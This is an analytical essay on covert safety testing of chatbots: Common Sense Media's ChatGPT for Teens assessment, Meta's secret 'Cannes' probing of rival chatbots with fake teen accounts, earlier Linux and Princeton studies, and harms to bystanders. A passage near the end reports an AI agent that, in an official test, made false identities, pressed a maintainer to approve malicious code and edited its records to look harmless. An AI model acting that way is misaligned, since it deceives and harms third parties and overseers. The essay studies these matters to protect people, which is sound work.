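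The results from accounts linked for less than three hours were still informative. Alerts don't start working as soon as accounts are linked, and OpenAI mentioned this delay on its help page only after it received the Institute's draft. Until then, a parent who linked accounts because she was worried about her daughter that evening would have had no warning that the alerts weren't working yet.

### The safeguards that held

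ChatGPT refused every request that the Institute classed as romantic or sexual roleplay, both before and after launch. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. The clinicians considered much of its advice in the second round to be sound, and some of it better than in the first. In one series of messages, ChatGPT refused to help a 13-year-old hide her behaviour from her mother, recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told her to see a doctor.

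Other protections worked less reliably. ChatGPT said it would not act out a violent scene, then began to do so in the next sentence. It still talked like a friend. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to it too much, it replied, as it had before the launch, that she didn't have to stop. With Study Mode off, a reminder about the mode appeared in 91% of homework runs, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments.

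The Institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer a safe version. It rated two of its eight principles as unacceptable, four as high risk and two as moderate, but the overall rating is not an average of these scores. The Institute requires ChatGPT to provide a suitable resource at least 95% of the time for each of the severe harms it calls Red Lines, and a failure on any of them makes the safety score unacceptable. After launch, ChatGPT provided a suitable resource in 88% of its replies about suicide and self-harm. The 95% threshold is reasonable for replies to a suicidal child, but it means the rating can stay the same while much of the product improves.

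### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fried that the company welcomed rigorous independent evaluation but did not believe the testing "accurately reflects how ChatGPT's teen safeguards work in practice" (*Not safe for kids*, 2026). OpenAI made four specific objections.

The first was the linking delay. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the "bulk" of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active. This is a serious objection to the alert experiment, but it doesn't affect the findings on homework or missing hotlines, because neither depends on an alert reaching a parent.

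OpenAI also objected to the test of its age estimates. Testers had registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like young adolescents for seven days, in about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually said that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teen mode. OpenAI says that it deliberately uses several signals, that an estimate can take up to two weeks, and that users get some added protections while they wait. The test was too short to show that a two-week process fails, but it does show that a child who says she is 13 can spend a week without the full protections, which many parents would consider a fault.

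This is also the test in which acting is most likely to distort the result. The software is supposed to distinguish teenagers from adults, partly by when and how they use the service, and the testers were presumably adults. If so, the software classified them correctly. That defence is less convincing when a message stated an age, because OpenAI could apply the stricter mode whenever a user claims to be 13, though this would also restrict some adults who are joking or quoting someone.

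On crisis referrals, OpenAI cited its own larger-scale data, which showed an increase in the hotlines displayed to users under 18 during the same period. Fried gives no figures and doesn't say whether the increase was in the total number of hotlines or in the share of crisis conversations that included one. If it was in the total, OpenAI and the Institute could both be right. Suppose teenagers had 1,000 crisis conversations in July and 33%, or 330, included a hotline. If they had 1,600 in September, after school had started, and 23% included one, the total would rise to 368 even though each conversation had become less likely to include a hotline.

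On homework, the testers found that pupils could leave Study Mode during Study Hours by deleting a short prefix from a message. OpenAI confirmed that pupils can leave and said this was intentional, after consulting teenagers and education experts. Nobody disputes the testers' finding, and a real pupil could do the same. The disagreement is over whether a parent who sets Study Hours should expect them to keep a child in Study Mode.

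### Whether staged conversations count

Operators often object that test conversations do not represent real use. The strength of this objection depends on whether the tester claims that a safeguard can fail or that it fails for a particular share of real users.

A single clear failure is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, even if the conversation was unusual, provided that the account was set up properly and a real user could plausibly have sent the messages. One persona kept returning to a refused request under new pretexts. OpenAI could object that testers do this, but distressed teenagers may do it too, and the persona's first messages were already explicit enough to deserve a response.

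The claim about real users needs far more evidence. The overall rate at which crisis conversations include a hotline is

*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …,

where each *r* is the rate for one kind of crisis and each *w* is that kind's share of all crisis conversations. The Institute measured something like the *r* values. After launch, ChatGPT named a hotline in 77% of replies about suicide and self-harm but only 3% of replies about depression. If real crisis conversations were divided equally between the two, the overall rate would be 40%. If nine in ten concerned suicide or self-harm, it would be about 70%. The Institute's figure of 23% reflects the mix of subjects in its own 201 prompts, which its staff chose to cover many conditions and not to match what teenagers send.

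The *r* values also have a weakness, because the Institute ran hundreds of prompts on about a dozen conditions through the same accounts, with ChatGPT's memory on. Few 13-year-olds describe psychosis, mania, purging and drug use within a few weeks, and earlier conversations may have influenced later replies. The alert experiment used new accounts with one persona each, which was more realistic.

The design therefore supports the claim that several safeguards can fail, that they often do on the prompts tested, and that pupils can get past the homework safeguard almost whenever they want. It can't be used to estimate how many real teenagers go without help. The Institute mostly respects this limit by referring to the conditions "we tested", but it also says in its summary that the guardrails "frequently don't work", which a parent could easily read as a statement about ordinary use.

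OpenAI is in a better position to estimate the real rate, but it can't do so from its logs alone. It can count the alerts it sent, but someone would have to read conversations the software didn't flag to find the emergencies it missed. Clinicians would have to label a random sample of teenagers' conversations, under strict privacy rules, and compare their judgements with the alerts. An operator that calls a test unrepresentative and has the only representative data ought to publish such an estimate, and OpenAI's reply about hotlines falls well short of that.

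### Notice, money and politics

After the launch announcement, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* announced that the Institute would test the new mode and publish a full assessment, and listed the questions it wanted to answer. OpenAI could therefore have expected a test without being able to identify the test accounts. It had no such notice before the first round.

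The Institute also treated OpenAI fairly before publication. It sent the company a draft for factual review, made corrections where it thought them justified and gave OpenAI no control over the conclusions. This gave OpenAI a chance to find mistakes, but not time to repair the product. The published assessment describes the dates, account types, settings, personas and main limitations in enough detail for outsiders to criticise the work. Google had complained that it could not review the prompts for an earlier Common Sense Media assessment, according to *Google Gemini Rated High Risk for Kids and Teens*. The most important omission from the ChatGPT for Teens assessment is the number of accounts linked for more than three hours.

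The two organisations also have financial ties. The Youth AI Safety Institute lists the OpenAI Foundation among its funders, along with Anthropic and Pinterest, and says it has complete editorial independence. The OpenAI Foundation's funding would give the Institute a reason to be lenient, but the harsh rating suggests that it was not. Anthropic's funding could create the opposite bias, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* notes that Common Sense Media has rated Claude a "moderate risk" and ChatGPT-5 a "high risk". That difference could simply reflect the products, and nothing in the October assessment points to favouritism, but OpenAI has good reason to want the full data when a competitor helps fund the Institute.

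Common Sense Media and OpenAI went from political opponents to allies in a short time. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a child-safety bill co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, which California's governor vetoed in October 2025. In January 2026 the two dropped their competing ballot proposals and backed a joint one. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the measure would have required chatbots to alert parents to signs of self-harm and companies to undergo independent safety audits. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other child-safety groups called its protections insufficient.

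Common Sense Media had a public position on parental alerts and outside audits before it tested whether the alerts worked, and a bad result would strengthen its case for both. This is a reason to check its interpretation closely, particularly on the alerts, where it preferred its own explanation to OpenAI's without repeating the experiment. The homework results are less open to this doubt because anyone with a teen account could check them in an afternoon.

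## Meta's fake teenage accounts on rival chatbots

Meta used fake teenage accounts to test ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters. It did this a year before Common Sense Media published the results of its own test of ChatGPT with fake teenagers, but Meta kept its results private. The project, which Meta called Cannes, became public at the end of June 2026, when the magazine WIRED reported on it. According to 凤凰网科技's *Meta内部项目曝光* (2026), WIRED based its report on internal Meta documents and five people familiar with the work.

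### How Cannes worked

Meta gave the project to Covalen, a Dublin outsourcing firm, and hundreds of contractors did the testing. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* reports that the contractors opened accounts with birthdates that made the users under 18, sent the chatbots text and images, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One spreadsheet listed the invented users' names, throwaway email addresses, passwords and dates of birth. The contractors sent more than 45,000 prompts in one round that ended in August 2025. The project was still running on 21 April 2026.

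WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more about eating disorders, and at least 239 about sex or romance. Others involved drugs, profanity and racial slurs. Many were written in the voice of a child in crisis, and they were usually meant to draw out answers that a chatbot's safety systems should block. The contractors worked in French and Spanish as well as English, according to 爱范儿's *ChatGPT这些翻车回答，居然是Meta找外包干的* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the story.

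Much less is known about the replies. ThePrint's *Meta asked workers to pose as minors* mentions one, in which a chatbot refused to help a supposed high-school pupil find drugs. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* notes that the documents WIRED saw don't show what Meta did with the data. Almost nobody outside Meta and Covalen has seen the answers, so any verdict on Cannes rests on the questions and the secrecy.

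### What the companies said

Meta did not deny the work. It called testing and benchmarking chatbots for age-appropriate answers "a responsible, industry-standard practice" and said it doesn't use competitor benchmarking to train its own models. Character.AI said that it had not authorised the tests and that they violated its terms of service. OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. Google said it had not approved the testing and didn't know its purpose, and that its own checks had shown Gemini responding in line with its policies. The Next Web writes that all three companies' terms bar this kind of testing, but Google told WIRED it could not tell from the available information whether Meta had broken its rules.

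Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI-evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, read a sample of the prompts for WIRED. 爱范儿 reports that she accepted that data comparing chatbots are useful, but objected to the project's scale, opacity and deliberate concealment from the companies. She said a long project using fake children's accounts was outside what people usually mean by industry-standard evaluation. She thought the project belonged to a "governance gray zone" in which a company can use safety to excuse "anticompetitive practices".

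The evidence does not support calling Cannes "anticompetitive". A company that studies a rival's product to improve its own is competing, and its customers usually benefit. Cannes would have harmed competition if, for example, Meta had used the results to get restrictions imposed on its rivals but not on itself, and nobody has shown that it did. Chowdhury's argument about industry standards is stronger, because even if every AI company secretly did the same thing, that would show only that the practice was common.

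Meta had taken a different view of this method when its own chatbots were tested. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that its testers, using accounts labelled as under-age, had got Meta's chatbots to engage in sexual roleplay. According to DailyAI's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Exposed* (2025), Meta called the investigation "manipulative and unrepresentative" of how people normally use its chatbots. Four months later, Meta's contractors finished sending 45,000 prompts to rival chatbots from accounts labelled as under-age. Many of the prompts were designed to provoke bad answers, so if provocation makes the newspaper's results worthless, it makes Meta's worthless too.

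No regulator or rival appears to have taken public action over Cannes by early December 2026. The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI and child safety covers Meta, OpenAI and Google, but it began in September 2025, nine months before the story broke.

### The case for benchmarking rivals

Meta had good reason to want to know how other chatbots answer children, because it was under pressure to make its own safer after the Journal's report. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbots, which had allowed "sensual" conversations with minors. The leak confirms that Meta's standards needed improvement, but it can't have prompted the big round of testing, which must have been well under way by then.

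Comparing chatbots is a sensible way to improve them, because there is no agreed figure for how often a chatbot should, for example, refer a child who mentions self-harm to a helpline. If Meta's chatbot did so 60% of the time and Gemini did so 90% of the time, Meta's engineers would know that 90% was achievable. They could also read Gemini's replies to see how it did this without lecturing the child. Ticong (2026) argues in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* that such improvements could reach a great many teenagers, because Meta builds its chatbot into apps where they already message, browse and follow people.

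Meta's competitors had no obligation to give it the figures if asked, and they had an incentive to choose flattering ones. Published rules would help a little. Willison (2025) says Meta's leaked document runs to more than 200 pages, and calls such documents some of the best documentation of how these systems should behave. He wants AI companies to be more open about them. But these documents describe the behaviour a company intends, so a competitor that wants to know what responses children actually receive has to examine the product.

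Charities have never tested on Meta's scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used sixty prepared prompts in its test of ChatGPT, and Common Sense Media used a little over 4,000. Meta could pay for ten times that number, in several languages and on three services at once. Even if ChatGPT had received all 45,000 prompts, the load on its computers would have equaled less than two seconds of normal traffic.

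### The case that safety was a cover

If a contractor discovered that ChatGPT gave a supposed 13-year-old dangerous advice, the children most obviously at risk were ChatGPT's users, and Meta apparently did nothing for them. Only Meta's own product could benefit from the finding. An internal Covalen document described the project as "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking" and said Meta was getting "critical datasets for model comparison and compliance". Comparing models is useful for safety, but companies also do it to find out how far ahead their competitors are.

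Meta's promise about training is narrow, because a company can use a rival's answers without training a model on them. It can write them into its guidelines, adjust its filters until the two products refuse the same things, or show them to advertisers or senators. One former contractor suspected that Meta was quietly taking rivals' data to feed into its own systems. Google had earlier done something similar, according to a Business Insider report that The Next Web cites. Its contractors compared the Bard chatbot's answers with ChatGPT's and rewrote Bard's to match or beat them. That precedent supports Meta's claim that companies commonly test each other's products, but it also suggests they do so to catch up.

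Comparing its chatbot with rivals' can also lead a company to weaken its safeguards. DailyAI cites the Journal's report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted fewer ethical guardrails to make Meta's AI more engaging and help it compete with ChatGPT and Claude. A manager with that aim could search the Cannes spreadsheets for signs that Meta's AI was refusing more requests than it needed to.

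A rival's failures with children are also politically useful. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle a case in which American states accused it of deliberately designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reports that Meta will pay $12 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar penalties and limits on teenagers' use. Meta then published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same protections. It presumably wanted this, even though it would help trigger the extra $5 billion payment, because Meta would lose fewer users to the limits if its competitors had them too. Platformer described the letter as a "game of prisoner's dilemma" presented as moral leadership. The settlement covers social media and came a year after the largest known Cannes round, so it isn't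 direct evidence of why Meta tested chatbots. But it shows that Meta cares how strictly regulators treat its competitors, and a file of their chatbots' worst answers to children could help it argue for stricter treatment.

The testing could have been both safety work and a way to mine rivals, although The Next Web concludes that it cannot have been both. A safety engineer and a strategist could use the same spreadsheet of results, and the contractors who filled it in would have no way of knowing. Meta could settle much of the question by showing which of its safeguards changed after each round of testing and who received the results. Without that evidence, the known facts are enough to reject "safety" as a complete defence, but they don't prove that it was a pretence.

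### Changing one fact at a time

Critics of Cannes object to the false identities, the number of prompts, the commercial motive, the private results and the treatment of the contractors. One way to find out which of these matter is to change them one at a time and ask whether the project becomes acceptable.

Without false ages, neither Meta nor Common Sense Media would have had a reliable way to see how chatbots respond to teenagers. The false ages therefore can't be what makes Cannes worse than Common Sense Media's testing, though they do mean that Meta needed a justification.

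The number of prompts is easier to defend than it looks. If *n* prompts each get a yes-or-no score, such as whether the reply mentions a helpline, the 95% margin of error is at most about

0.98/√*n*.

A tester needs about 400 prompts for a margin of error of five percentage points. Three chatbots and five subjects would make 15 combinations, or 6,000 prompts. Scoring three languages and two age groups separately would raise that to 36,000, so 45,000 is within reason for a serious comparison.

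Crisis messages raise a separate concern because people may read them. If "hundreds" of the 3,748 prompts means at least 200, and the whole August round had the same mix, the contractors sent at least 2,400 messages about suicide or self-harm. It is unknown whether any reached a human reviewer. If one in ten did, and each took ten minutes, reviewers at the three companies would have spent at least 40 hours on messages from fictional children. Meta could have reduced this time by sending only as many crisis messages as it needed for a rough comparison and using milder messages for the rest of the test. It could also have given the companies the account names afterwards, but that would have meant admitting to the test.

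If a charity had run the same project, it would have had better motives and no product to sell. But if, like Meta, it had kept the results to itself, its position would have been worse than Meta's. Meta could at least use the answers to protect teenagers on its own services, whereas the charity would have deceived three companies and upset its own staff for no benefit to anyone. People who think a charity would have made Cannes acceptable are probably assuming that it would have published the results, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did, and publication would account for most of the difference.

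The commercial motive still matters, for the same reason Blinkhorn distrusted the insurer that planned to send false patients to its clinics. A company that profits from its rivals' failures will be tempted to look for the failures that suit it and keep quiet about its own. If Meta had published only the replies that made ChatGPT look bad, readers would have been right to treat them as advertising. To be credible, Meta would have needed to publish its own chatbots' results on the same prompts, or give everything to an independent body to score.

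Whether the tester shares its results matters more than anything else in judging a covert test. After the Journal published its findings, Meta complained about the newspaper's method, but also said it had taken additional measures to make it harder for users to push its chatbots into extreme conversations. OpenAI, Google and Character.AI had no chance to act on Meta's results, because they did not know about Cannes until WIRED told them.

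Meta probably had something to report. Even if the chatbots gave a dangerous answer only once in 10,000 prompts, the chance of getting none in 45,000 would be about 1%, provided the failures were independent, and these prompts were designed to cause failures. Many of the failures would have been minor, and Meta had no duty to report those to its competitors. A reply that could lead a child to serious harm is different, because Meta could have warned the company by email, and the company could then have protected other children who asked the same thing.

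Sending that email would have revealed the fake accounts, and OpenAI could then have closed them under its ban on unsolicited safety testing. A charity faces the same risk, but Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, and its lawyers could have sent the warning through an intermediary. Meta also had a reason to stay silent that a charity doesn't have, because a rival that never hears about a fault keeps being blamed for it. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that in October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations. Nothing suggests that Meta kept quiet in the hope of such a lawsuit. But a company in its position gains when a competitor is in trouble, so it shouldn't be the only one to decide whether a dangerous answer is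 worth reporting.

If Meta had promptly reported the serious failures and published the full results, including its own, Cannes would have been defensible and rather valuable research. The excessive number of crisis messages and the treatment of the people who sent them would still have been problems.

### The people who posed as children

The project would have harmed contractors even if OpenAI, Google and Character.AI had all agreed to it, because they would still have spent their days writing as suicidal children and reading the replies. One told WIRED of seeing "a lot of things I wish I hadn't". The images contractors sent included pills, knives and nooses. Others feared that they might be creating or preserving child abuse material. Two lawyers who specialise in online speech later reviewed examples for WIRED and thought the material did not cross into soliciting abuse material or into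 illegal obscenity, an assessment the contractors needed from their employer before they started.

They also seem not to have known what the work was for, since the former contractor had to guess whether Meta was taking its rivals' data. Riach and Rich's objection to keeping testers uninformed is especially strong here, because a person may be willing to read distressing conversations to protect children but not to help one company catch up with another.

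Refusing was probably difficult. On 27 April 2026, six days after Cannes was last known to be active, Covalen told staff that 720 jobs on Meta projects were at risk, according to the Irish news site The Journal. More than 500 of them were in AI annotation, the work of writing and labelling examples for AI systems. Workers had already gone on strike in January over redundancy pay and union recognition.

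Migrant workers had even less freedom. The Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online* reports an interview with a woman who had spent 14 months at Covalen annotating for Meta. She said that training Meta's own AI, which covered suicide and child exploitation, required trainers to "think like a predator". In Ireland, a worker on a general employment permit who loses a job has six months to find another. Some contracts also bar people from working for six months, through any agency, for a company that has made them redundant. A contractor with both such a permit and such a clause can't work for the most obvious new employer during the six months she has to find a job.

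An employer that wants people to do this work should explain its purpose and let them move to other tasks without losing pay or becoming more likely to be laid off. It should also offer counselling that is kept confidential from managers. Much of the work didn't need people. Figueira and colleagues automated the sending of messages and most of the scoring, though their subject was far milder. An automated test would have broken some services' rules on bots, but Meta was already ignoring its rivals' terms. Software could have copied thousands of replies into a spreadsheet without a contractor reading each one.

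## The Linux patches and the Princeton privacy emails: tests that burdened people

Meta's contractors knew that the children they played did not exist, but other people affected by a covert test may not know that its scenario is invented. Researchers can overlook these people if they think they are testing only a system. Computer scientists made this mistake in two well-known studies that did not involve AI.

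### The Linux patches

Linux is a free operating system that runs on many servers. Programmers propose changes to its core, the kernel, by emailing short pieces of code called patches, and experienced developers called maintainers decide which to accept. In August 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether maintainers would notice a patch that fixed a small bug but opened a security hole.

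Wu and Lu (2020) describe the procedure in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They used software to find three places in the kernel that were one condition short of a security hole, and three real minor bugs whose patches could supply that condition. For each bug, they wrote a patch of fewer than five lines that also supplied the condition, and emailed it from an account that hid who they were. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they immediately pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and sent a correct one. No flawed code entered Linux.

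This procedure protected Linux's users but not the maintainers' time. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) mentions a reviewer who had tried to mentor the supposed contributor. Wu and Lu admitted wasting maintainers' time and said they had considered the problem but found no better design.

The researchers believed they were studying a process rather than people, so they did not consult their university's review board until critics objected to a summary of the paper that Lu had posted on Twitter. The board agreed that the work was not human research and issued an exemption letter. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, had already accepted the paper. According to Corbet (2021), in *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*, four reviewers had scored it in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer briefly raised a possible ethical concern,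 but nobody followed it up.

The dispute escalated in April 2021, when members of the group submitted five more patches, from a new bug-finding project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, took them for another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. The university later said the patches were poor in quality but submitted in good faith. The computer science department suspended the research, and the team apologised and withdrew the conference paper within weeks.

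The kernel developers then had to decide whether they could trust the university's earlier work. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board had 435 earlier contributions reviewed again, of which 349 were correct and 39 still needed fixing. Another LWN reader counted 85 developers whom the board thanked for the work. If each contribution took 15 minutes, the re-review took about 109 hours, far longer than anyone could have spent on a few patches of under five lines. The 39 repairs were worth having, but most of the effort went into confirming that work done in good faith was sound.

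The University of Minnesota researchers explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they had not asked permission because the maintainers "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". That was a good reason not to warn every maintainer, but it did not justify telling nobody. One LWN reader compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that employers send to see which staff click on them, and another replied that somebody senior authorises those. A senior kernel developer could have approved the Minnesota test, set limits on it and kept it from the reviewers.

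Kernel developers have since given researchers clearer guidelines, issued by the advisory board, under which developers consent to good-faith contributions. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) follows these guidelines. Its researchers submitted fixes for 32 problems and reported whether the maintainers accepted them. Their ethics committee granted a waiver because the researchers would not deceive anyone.

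### The Princeton emails

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act let people ask companies for the data held about them. Few websites explain how they handle such requests. In 2021 Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University and colleagues there and at Radboud University in the Netherlands set out to study how websites handle them.

Mayer explains on the study's website that software chose sites from a list of popular websites and from data on sites that track users across the web. It then searched each site for the right email address. When confidence in the address was low, the software sent nothing. When confidence was higher, it sent a message describing the study, and when confidence was highest, it sent one or several emails that posed as questions from ordinary users. The team therefore had an honest version of its email but used the deceptive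 version when it was most likely to reach the right person.

The Princeton review board examined the methods in advance and decided that the study was not human subjects research. The study was about websites' policies, and the emails did not ask for personal information.

Many recipients had no legal department. MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that they included nonprofits and bloggers. The emails asked for a reply within 45 days, and MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that their wording left some people afraid of regulators or a lawsuit. Jeff Kosseff, a cybersecurity law professor, drew attention to the study on Twitter. Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) quotes him as writing that even he would need to research the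 answers, that many businesses would have to pay outside lawyers, and that "they have no idea they're taking part in a study."

When a student covertly tests a pharmacist by asking about a blocked nose, the test can be defended on the grounds that the pharmacist is only doing ordinary work. That defence doesn't apply when the test is a privacy request sent to a blogger who has never had one.

Mayer at first answered complaints by offering to discuss the study's goals and safeguards. One recipient called this "the wrong response" in a message on The Mail Archive and copied in Princeton's lawyers. The team stopped sending emails on 15 December. Mayer then apologised, took personal responsibility and promised to write up the study as a case for teaching research ethics. The following week the team began telling recipients that they could ignore the emails, and on 31 December it deleted every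 response.

The recipients therefore spent time and legal fees on a study that produced no findings. The data might have been poor anyway, since some sites may have written a privacy procedure only because the email alarmed them. Website owners who have received a fake request also have reason to doubt later ones, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests in *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* that the study may have made it harder for real users to exercise their rights.

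### Why the boards found no human subjects

The Minnesota board's answer is hard to defend even under the American definition of a human subject, which covers only people about whom a researcher gathers information, because the experiment depended on whether particular maintainers would spot a flaw. One of the researchers who had complained to the conference wrote on LWN that the experiment was plainly research on people, and that wasting their time without consent harmed them.

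The Princeton board had a better case under the definition. Its decision is more troubling because the board could apply the rules correctly and still approve emails that frightened bloggers. An email operator, also writing on The Mail Archive, objected that every website has a person behind it who has to deal with what arrives.

Review boards may also lack the expertise to see what a technical study will do, and they usually stop reviewing a study once they find that it involves no people. Researchers can then treat that finding as approval. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers from the four top security conferences of 2024. They found that authors mostly reported matters such as board approval and rarely weighed harms against benefits.

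Security conferences have since tightened their checks. The IEEE symposium set up a research ethics committee to examine papers that reviewers flag, and the USENIX Security conference now requires every submission to discuss ethics. These checks discourage bad studies, but they come after the researchers have sent the emails. A board could prevent more harm by asking, before a study starts, who will have to do something because of it. For a chatbot test, that depends on where the operator sends the conversation.

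### When a conversation leaves the chatbot

OpenAI has published more about this than most operators. What happens after its staff review a flagged conversation depends on whom the user seems likely to hurt:

| The user appears to be | People OpenAI may tell after human review |
|---|---|
| An adult at risk of self-harm, with a trusted contact | The contact |
| An adult at risk of self-harm, with no trusted contact | Nobody outside the company, under its published policies |
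| A teenager in acute distress, with a linked parent | The parent, by email, text and phone alert |
| Anyone who may be about to harm others | The police, if the risk is imminent and credible |

In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI said it was still working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in danger and it could not reach a parent. It also said it would rather alert a parent by mistake than stay silent.

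OpenAI investigates the most serious violence cases for longer and consults mental health experts on the difficult ones. It keeps its criteria flexible enough to cover users who don't name a victim, a weapon or a date. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

Anthropic also reports users. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude that she planned to shoot up a sheriff's office. Software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company told the police, who arrested her on a felony charge of making a written threat. The sheriff said she had used Claude like a "diary". Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two such referrals in six weeks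 and notes that Anthropic has published no threshold for making them. A tester therefore can't find out beforehand what would lead Anthropic to report a conversation to the police.

### Following a feigned crisis

When a tester poses as a suicidal 14-year-old on ChatGPT, the first reply takes up no one's time. But if the software flags the conversation, a reviewer has to read an account of a child's despair and decide quickly whether it is real.

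Other users may then wait longer. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. The delay a test causes depends on how much spare time such a team has. If reviewers can handle *c* cases an hour and *a* real ones arrive, a batch of *k* false cases takes

*k*/(*c* − *a*)

hours to clear. A team that can handle 30 cases an hour and receives 28 real ones would need ten hours to recover from 20 false ones. If it took cases in order, a real user who wrote just after the batch arrived would wait an extra 40 minutes. The same batch would clear in two hours if only 20 real cases arrived each hour. An outside tester knows neither number.

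Next, OpenAI may alert the linked parent. A colleague who is posing as the parent and knows about the test can record the alert as a result. But if the tester has borrowed her sister's phone without explaining why, the sister gets a message saying that a child is in trouble.

OpenAI explains that its trusted contact feature for adults works only after the contact accepts an invitation. This makes the feature look safer, but accepting the role is different from agreeing to take part in a test. The contact receives an alert that self-harm came up and a request to check in, but not the conversation itself. A friend who had accepted the invitation in good faith would have good reason to believe that the tester was in danger.

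A feigned threat of violence can burden people outside the AI company. Huxiu's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026) describes a former Goldman Sachs analyst who told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI's reviewers passed the conversation to the FBI, which passed it to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared the chats with text messages he had sent her. If a tester had invented both people, the detectives would have had no text messages to compare, but they would still have had to look for the woman before concluding that she didn't exist. They might also have found and frightened a real woman with the same name.

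The company may be particularly reluctant to dismiss a doubtful case now. After the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI staff had known about the attacker's chats months earlier but the company had not reported the attacker. That failure gives it good reason to report a tester who convincingly poses as a killer.

### Services that send messages and place orders

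A chatbot that can only reply to messages can disturb people only if its operator or user acts on a reply. Some AI services can send emails, make bookings and buy things, so a harmless-looking request can reach a third party within seconds. If a tester asks an assistant to book a table for eight to see whether it checks the date, a restaurant may be left with eight empty seats. The assistant could also email the wrong person or agree to a cancellation fee.

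An AI agent can also do things that nobody asked for. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute set agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, created false identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

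The agent had more or less repeated the Minnesota experiment, without the promise to stop the patch in time. The institute found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, in ten of 122 runs with seven models. Some involved sending malicious files to real people. The test was unusual because the institute had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and misconfigured some prompts. But it was an official test run by specialists, and they had no purpose-built system for monitoring it live. General monitoring eventually detected the abnormal network traffic. "You just don't test without monitoring," said Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

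### Invented users in the records

A test can also mislead people after it ends. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people read real ChatGPT prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. If some of those prompts come from adult testers posing as desperate teenagers, the readers may mistake an adult's idea of how such teenagers sound for how they really sound.

Invented users distort a small service's figures most in rare categories. If ten real users a month mention self-harm and testers add 40 invented ones, the operator will think the problem is five times as common as it is. If the operator then learns most of the cases were fake, it may take the real ones less seriously. Testers can reduce these effects by opting out of having their chats used for training, where the service allows it, and by telling the operator afterwards which accounts to leave out of its figures.

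### Keeping a test away from bystanders

The simplest precaution is to stop before anyone outside the test has to respond. Most questions about a chatbot's behaviour can be answered from its replies alone. A tester checking whether it offers a crisis hotline can end the conversation once that is clear, without adding a suicide method and a deadline. ChatGPT tells an adult user when it may notify a trusted contact, which gives the tester one clear point to stop. A reviewer may already be about to read the conversation by then, so the tester should tell the operator at once that it was a test.

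A tester who types that it was all a test also needs to give the name of an organisation and a telephone number that somebody answers, so that the reviewer can check. Someone in real danger might make the same claim to avoid attention, so a careful reviewer should not believe it on its own.

Everyone the test might contact should have agreed to take part, including the supposed parent, the trusted contact and anyone an assistant might message. For bookings and purchases, the tester can set up a dummy shop or ask a real one to help. If neither is possible, the test should end at the confirmation screen, much as the students in the German pharmacy study left before buying the nasal spray.

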